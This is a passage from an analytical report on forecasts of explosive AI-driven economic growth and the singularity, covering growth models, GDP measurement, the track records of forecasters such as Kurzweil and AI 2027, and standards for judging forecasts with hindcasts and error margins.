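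### Double-digit growth, for and against

To explain their forecasts, the economists in the survey most often cited slow and uneven adoption, since electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to measurably affect productivity. They also cited ageing populations, falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Moll and Imas consider double-digit growth within 10 or 15 years extremely unlikely, and anyone who expects it has to explain why these obstacles would matter less this time.

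Sustained double-digit growth is a demanding forecast, since ten years at 10% instead of 2% would leave output about twice as large.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three reasons to think it could. AI workers can multiply as investment grows, which restores the old loop between output and innovators. Their number can rise very quickly. And if machines take over many tasks within a few years, the whole gain arrives in those years. The third reason doesn't depend on any feedback, and the weak-links formula shows how strong it is. Suppose machines make 30% of tasks free and unlimited. The extra growth per year then depends on how long this takes, on the elasticity of substitution (σ), and on whether the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks:

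| | Over ten years | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3, workers don't move | 1.5% | 5% |
| σ = 0.3, workers move | 5% | 19% |
| σ = 0.5, workers don't move | 3.6% | 13% |
| σ = 0.5, workers move | 7% | 27% |

Growth can reach double digits for a few years even with strong bottlenecks, if automation is fast and displaced workers quickly find useful work. It then falls back unless machines keep taking over new tasks.

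The GATE model gives similar results. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, which surprised the model's builders. Growth above 30% requires automating about 50–70% of tasks. Cunningham quotes another passage from Epoch's work in which growth is only 12% with 40% of tasks automated, presumably under less favourable settings.

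GATE also implies that the best level of AI investment in 2025 was about $25 trillion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent less than 2% of that on capital projects that year, about $448 billion, according to an Epoch estimate cited by Karger and colleagues. This gap counts against using the model's dates as forecasts, because its fast growth depends on investment on a scale that nobody is attempting. A defender can explain the gap by saying that the model's planner knows how well AI will work, while real investors don't, and that nobody could have bought that many chips, but the model's growth still depends on that investment. Epoch recommends the model for qualitative insights only.

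Defenders of fast growth can point to past cases to answer the claim that societies can't absorb such rapid change. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth, Tamay Besiroglu notes that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. Their institutions, building industries and workers coped. But those countries were mostly copying technology and methods that already worked elsewhere, while an economy at the frontier would have to work out for itself how to use AI. Catch-up growth is therefore good evidence that double-digit growth is physically and politically possible, but weaker evidence that AI would bring it to the United States.

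Forecasters disagree most about how long the transition will take. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* cites an estimate of four years between AI that can do 20% of human tasks and AI that can do all of them. Economists who compare AI with electricity expect the transition to take decades. These forecasts could both be right, because the four-year estimate is about what AI can do, while the economists are predicting how firms will use it.

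### What GDP would record

Forecasters may disagree partly because they measure growth differently. Musk based his prediction of triple-digit growth on the idea that "applied intelligence" is a proxy for economic growth. Applied intelligence is a poor proxy for GDP growth, because a product that becomes nearly free can lose almost all its weight in GDP.

For example, suppose people spend 10% of their budgets on AI services. The price halves every year, people respond by buying 41% more each year (an elasticity of 0.5), and nothing else in the economy changes. In the first year, AI adds about 3 percentage points to GDP growth. In the sixth year it adds about 0.6 points, because AI has fallen to 2% of spending, even though its use is still growing 41% a year.

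This is partly sensible. If AI is nearly free, people already use it for everything they value highly, so one more hour is worth little to them. But the total value they get from it may far exceed what they pay. Economists call the difference consumer surplus, and GDP excludes it. Cunningham's collection of fourteen forecasts has a column for consumer surplus, and thirteen of the entries are "not discussed".

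Measured output can fall when free services replace paid ones. If a free AI consultation replaces a $200 visit to a doctor, measured output falls by $200, unless statisticians treat the consultation as the same product at a lower price.

The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) describes how GDP can overstate or understate AI's contribution. GDP includes the huge spending on data centres straight away, which can make the immediate contribution look too large. But companies often record the cost of training models and refining data as a running expense instead of an investment, and official figures can miss gains that spread to other firms, so the contribution can also look too small.

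An economist who forecasts 4% growth and a technologist who forecasts 30% could therefore be imagining a similar world. But this can't explain the whole range, because Clark's $44 trillion and GATE's 30% are figures for GDP or gross world product. They would be wrong if AI's benefits arrived but weren't counted in GDP.

### Different starting points

Economists and technologists also disagree about what counts as normal growth. In Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, one speaker jokes that economists will think a forecast of 10% growth by 2035 is insanely high, while AI people will think it is insanely low. Most economists start from the steady growth of the past 150 years and want evidence before they forecast a break from it. One participant in the Asterisk debate warns that a model becomes less trustworthy the further it is taken from the conditions it was built to explain. Besiroglu responds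 that over a longer history, farming and then industry each greatly sped up growth, so acceleration on this scale is perhaps "something of a historical norm". Neither side has much direct evidence, since no economy has had AI that could do most work.

Some economists accept that a break in the growth trend is possible. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. IBTimes UK's *'AI May Give Us Only a Few Years'* describes it as a call to prepare, not to slow AI development. The statement says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", so someone who sees a 14% chance of this happening by 2030 can sign it and still forecast growth of 2.5%.

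The same distinction helps interpret a survey result from October. The Forecasting Research Institute, where several of Karger's co-authors work, found that about 80% of each group it surveyed thought the world would change little by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The institute asked what people expected over four years instead of ten, not what they thought possible, and it didn't ask about GDP. Most people might see little change from 2026 in a world with 4% growth, but they would probably notice a rise in output of almost half.

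If views about AI progress drove growth forecasts, the forecasts should rise with optimism about AI. Karger and colleagues found some early evidence against this in a separate panel of experts surveyed in February 2026. The panel gave rapid AI progress a higher probability than the main survey's respondents did, but made almost the same economic forecasts.

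## Standards for judging a singularity forecast

Readers can't yet check whether growth will explode in the 2030s, but they can judge a forecast by how the forecaster reached it. A forecast deserves more trust if the forecaster names a measurable quantity, explains what makes it accelerate, and shows that the model beats simpler curves on data not used to fit it. The forecaster should also include all of the model's uncertainty in the predicted date, state where the equation stops applying, and make a prediction that could prove false within a year or two. These standards come from ordinary forecasting, where researchers have tested simple trend lines on dozens of technologies.

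### A quantity that anyone can measure

People can't score a forecast if they disagree about what it predicted. In 1999, for example, Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009, and the groups that scored them got different results. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong asked volunteers to rate 172 of the predictions on a scale from true to false. Among nine volunteers he recruited, 42% of the ratings were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. Among volunteers from a website, the figures were 30% and 57%. Kurzweil himself judged 102 of 108 predictions correct in one count and 127 of 147 in another.

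Part of the gap comes from how people divide the text into predictions. One volunteer marked as false the prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but the next clause, that local roads would still be conventional, counted as a separate success. Nobody scored rival forecasters from 1999 in the same way, so it is hard to say whether 42% is good. Many of the predictions were specific enough that guessing would have done much worse. Armstrong considered Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

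Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, volunteers rated 24% of them true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. Several of the failures were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images that could make the caller seem to be in the room. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) argues that he usually gets the direction right and the pace wrong, since many of his failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020. Getting the direction right is an achievement, but a forecast of a singularity in 2045 is mainly a claim about pace. Kurzweil would probably agree, since he began studying rates of change after noticing that technology businesses often fail through bad timing, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

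His forecast for computing power is much easier to judge. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second by 2023, and *Halfway to the Singularity* finds that the figure in his own data was about a hundred times lower. He also expected 10<sup>26</sup> by the mid-2040s. To reach that from 10<sup>14</sup> in 2023, computing per dollar would have to double about every six and a half months for 22 years.

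What a precise number measures can change over time. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same in any decade, but television sets change, so the price of a set is a poor measure of progress. Tokens per dollar has the same weakness, because a token from a 2026 model can be worth far more than one from a 2022 model. METR's time horizon avoids this problem, but only for the kinds of task in its suite.

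### A mechanism with links that researchers can test

A good fit to past growth is a weak reason to expect the growth to continue. Separate evidence for each step in the mechanism thought to drive it is a better reason, and also helps forecasters see what could break the trend.

Manufacturing costs show why the curve alone isn't enough to judge a forecast. Under one common rule, a generalised Moore's law, a product's cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Under another, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. If total production grows exponentially, the two rules give the same curve. For example, if cost falls 10% a year and total production grows 30% a year, total production doubles about every 2.6 years and each doubling lowers cost by 24%.

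Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies they studied, so they couldn't tell from their data whether time or experience brings costs down. The two explanations would lead to different forecasts if, say, solar panel production suddenly grew faster. Costs would then fall faster under Wright's law, which ties them to experience, but at the same rate as before under Moore's law, which ties them to time.

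AI forecasts have the same problem. Computing power, research staff and spending have all grown rapidly over the same years, so a curve of capability against date can't show what would happen if one of them slowed down. Models of the research loop do better by this standard because they give each link its own elasticity, which a company could measure by experiment. Kremer's population model also does fairly well, since he could test it on separated regions. The 1960 population formula rested only on a loose idea about coalitions, and it didn't account for how many children families chose to have.

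### Simpler curves and unseen data

A curve with extra adjustable parameters always fits past data at least as well as the same curve without them. To test whether the extra parameters capture anything real, researchers use a hindcast. They fit the model only to data from before some past date, forecast the years that followed, and compare the forecasts with what happened.

Without this step, the shape of a trend can stay unsettled even after a century of data. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six measures in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*: the performance of storage, transmission and calculation, and how much of each a dollar buys. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. They could reject a single exponential in every series because doubling times had shortened.

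Nagy and colleagues then compared three alternatives: a hyperbola, a double exponential like Kurzweil's, and two exponentials joined at a break. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, the broken exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the hyperbola scored better than the double exponential in four. The differences were too small to show which model was best. The three curves nearly coincide over the years with data but diverge widely a few decades later, and the dates at which the hyperbola becomes infinite were too uncertain to be useful. Nagy and colleagues fitted every curve to the whole record, and they warn that such fits are unreliable for forecasting.

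In a 2013 study, Nagy and colleagues used hindcasts to test six laws for predicting the cost of a technology. They fitted each law to the data before a given year, forecast later costs, and repeated this for other years. The data covered 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data each. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law by Nordhaus, in which cost depends on both time and production, fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so inconsistent that they removed it from the final comparison. Another law with an extra parameter did relatively badly at long horizons, probably because it also overfitted the data. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws in the final comparison.

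Wright's law predicts the cost at a given level of production, so the hindcasts in which it narrowly led used actual production figures that a real forecaster would not have had. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also assumes, explicitly, that future production is known. Hindcasting a model of AI research with the actual figures for computing power and staff would likewise test the link between effort and progress, but not the forecast date, which also depends on how much companies will spend.

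Few singularity models have been tested on data they were not fitted to. Roodman tested his model of world output this way by refitting it at successive dates, and it predicted too little growth for the Industrial Revolution and too much for recent decades. METR compared an exponential with a hyperbola on the same data it had fitted them to, and Pedersen's procedure did not compare the two.

### Ten years ahead from five years of data

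Five years of data from one technology are too few to show how large a forecast's errors will be, so Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, pooled data from 53 technologies. They assumed that each technology's cost follows an exponential trend plus random yearly shocks that accumulate. They made each forecast by extending the average yearly change over the previous five years. Repeating this from every possible starting year gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for at most 20 years ahead.

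On a logarithmic scale, the average squared error should grow in proportion to

τ + τ<sup>2</sup>/*m*

where τ (tau) is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that happen after the forecast. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, which matters more with every year of extrapolation. With five years of data, the expression equals 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 30 for a ten-year forecast. The squared error is therefore 25 times as large, and the typical error is five times as large.

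The actual errors grew at about this rate, though the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula implied. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to good and bad years coming in runs, and a version of the model that included such runs matched the errors well. The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although few of the series were long enough to test this.

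These results give a rough margin of error for AI. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, roughly in proportion to their speed. Suppose some measure of AI has doubled every year for five years, and a forecaster extends the trend ten more years to predict a thousandfold gain. With runs included, Farmer and Lafond's equations imply a typical error of about fiftyfold in either direction, so the gain could easily be 20-fold or 50,000-fold. At one doubling a year, a fiftyfold error equals about five and a half years of progress. A second fit to the same data, in which shocks grow more slowly than speed, gives an error of about four years.

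Having 16 years of data instead of five would reduce the typical error only from five and a half years to a little over four. Faster progress might not help much either. For a quantity that doubles every four months, as time horizons recently have, the two fits give typical errors of about five and a half and three years. But these figures are extrapolations, because nothing in the sample improved that fast. The closest was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months.

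All this applies to a plain exponential. A singularity forecast also has to estimate how quickly the growth rate itself rises, so its range of dates should be wider. The sample also somewhat favours forecasters, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen.

Roodman partly meets this standard. His range of 16 years either side of 2047 accounts for random shocks and uncertain parameters, but not for the chance that the equation is wrong. Pedersen's date, which he gives to the millisecond, accounts for none of the three.

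### Where the equation stops

Since every model with a blow-up date fails before that date, a forecaster should say how far to trust the equation.

Some economists have instead rejected equations that can't hold forever. Sandberg quotes a 2007 paper about an equation in which knowledge grows in proportion to a power of itself. If the exponent is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a future date, and if it is below 1, knowledge starts from zero at a definite past date. The paper rejects both as implausible, leaving only an exponent of exactly 1, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Sandberg objects that a simple model of a complex process needn't hold for all time. An equation meant only for 2020 to 2035 could have an exponent above or below 1, so judging it only over those years can either favor an accelerating model or count against it.

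The history of computing shows why a forecast should state the limits of the trends it extends. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* reports that processor clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004. Kurzweil's 2005 book still projected that they would keep rising to 2016, based on a 2002 industry roadmap. The capacity of DRAM, a common type of computer memory, quadrupled every three years for two decades but doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Hard drives had been getting cheaper for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed factories in 2011, and prices rose for a while.

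Meanwhile, computations per dollar stayed on their exponential trend, at least until the paper was written. Chip makers could no longer raise clock speeds as before, but they could put several processors on one chip. A broad measure can therefore outlast the trends in its components, which is a point in Kurzweil's favour. But a forecaster should also say which trend has to continue. If a singularity forecast requires larger training runs, for example, it might fail when the money for computers runs out, even if algorithms improve.

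METR sets a good example of stating limits by warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Chan and colleagues also do this well by spelling out the conditions for their tenfold speed-up.

### Predictions that could soon fail

A model that forecasts a singularity in 2045 should also predict something for next year that rival models don't, so that people can test it without waiting decades.

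The AI 2027 scenario stands out for making numerical predictions. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and concluded that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered the category averages the better guide.

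In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calculates that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay the transition further unless AI's own contribution to progress made up for the slowdown.

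AI Futures Project graded its own forecast, but it reported a result that counted against it, which makes the grade more credible than Kurzweil's. The weakest part of the grading is the measure of how much AI speeds up research. A reader pointed out that staff estimates of the speed-up in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. AI Futures Project replied that it would like much better data, and that its original estimate for early 2025 had been too high because a METR study of the subject had not yet come out.

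The grade tests the scenario's starting point more than its predicted intelligence explosion. The scenario predicted that AI would speed up research only modestly in 2025, so someone who expected no explosion could have made many of the same predictions. The 65% pace should also be compared with what a simple extension of earlier trends would have scored. The scenario did badly if that score would have been closer to 100%, and well if it would have been 50%.

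*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades the main predictions of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which expected AI to match people in general by 2027. It rates three predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also lists in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes the next test clearer because later readers can check whether the author changed the criteria.

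Experts who expected slower progress have made mistakes too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including AI experts and superforecasters, to predict events related to large risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. But both groups had underestimated progress on MMLU and two other AI benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and QuaLITY (questions about long texts), according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In the institute's newer panel, the median forecasts were low, but members disagreed substantially. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected the best AI to solve at least 60% of a set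 of hard programming problems by 2030.

The institute ran these surveys and scored them itself, though benchmark results leave less room for interpretation than Kurzweil's prediction about roads. Outside checks still helped. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *Introducing LEAP* that it revised its first report on the newer panel after titotal, the critic of AI 2027's curve, found an error in how it had framed a survey question. Researchers who score forecasts can also make simple mistakes. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that a spreadsheet error produced a well-known 2012 finding that AI experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed.

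Kurzweil was too optimistic about computing per dollar and about products that people would buy, while experts were too pessimistic about test scores. A singularity forecast usually includes both kinds of claim, since AI has to become very capable and then change research or the economy, so these records don't justify moving every date in the same direction.

### Events without precedent

Although a singularity has never happened, researchers can hindcast the parts of a model that describe ordinary times, such as how much extra research effort speeds up software progress. They can also estimate a forecasting method's rate of false alarms by applying it to past series whose growth later slowed, as world population growth did. If a method that finds blow-up dates in AI data also finds them in many of those series, its dates deserve little weight.

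The objection is partly right. If AI has so far contributed little to AI research, a model with strong feedback and one with none would predict nearly the same past. A hindcast could not distinguish them, so it would not provide evidence against the feedback. Past data also cannot show what happens when machines do all of the research. The argument for that step has to rest on the mechanism and on experiments inside AI companies, so the forecast should have a wider range.

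The same standards apply to forecasts of steady growth. Critics also worry that high standards protect the status quo, because people will assume steady growth until someone proves otherwise, but that would be a misuse of the standards. A single exponential failed in all six of the long computing series, and an economist who expects 2% growth through the 2040s should also say which developments in AI would make that forecast fail. The reason to prefer simpler curves is that complicated ones, such as Nordhaus's cost law, have done badly on new data. The simplest curve that predicts well is sometimes one that accelerates, so preferring simpler curves doesn't always mean preferring slower ones.

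A government does not need proof before it acts. A forecast that meets only some of the standards could still justify a 10% chance of an explosion, and a 10% chance of such a large change is worth preparing for. The standards help people decide how much probability to give a forecast, but the decision to act also depends on how much harm waiting would do.

The table rates typical models of each kind, so individual works can do better or worse.

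| Standard | Fits to long-run history | Economic models of automation | Models of AI speeding up AI research | Curves fitted to AI test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable quantity | Partly: output is well defined, but the early figures are guesses | Partly: GDP is well defined, the share of automated tasks isn't | Partly: efficiency is measurable, research effort only roughly | Mostly: time horizons have a natural unit, but long tasks are scarce |
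| Mechanism with testable links | Partly: Kremer's regions support it, but falling fertility broke one link | Yes: researchers can estimate each elasticity | Yes, but companies hold most of the data | No |
| Beats simpler curves on unseen data | No: Roodman's test went badly after 1700 | Not tested | Not tested | Not shown |
| All uncertainty carried into the date | Partly: includes the parameters but not the equation | Partly: gives scenarios, usually without probabilities | Partly: gives wide ranges for *r* but rarely tries other equations | Rarely |
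| Stated range of validity | Rarely | Partly: states its assumptions but often runs for a century | Mostly: treats the infinity as the point where the model fails | Partly: METR gives an upper limit, but many who extend its curve ignore it |
| Near-term predictions that could fail | Yes, and recent growth has been too slow | Weak: rival paths can look alike for decades | Yes, if companies publish what they measure | Yes, within months |
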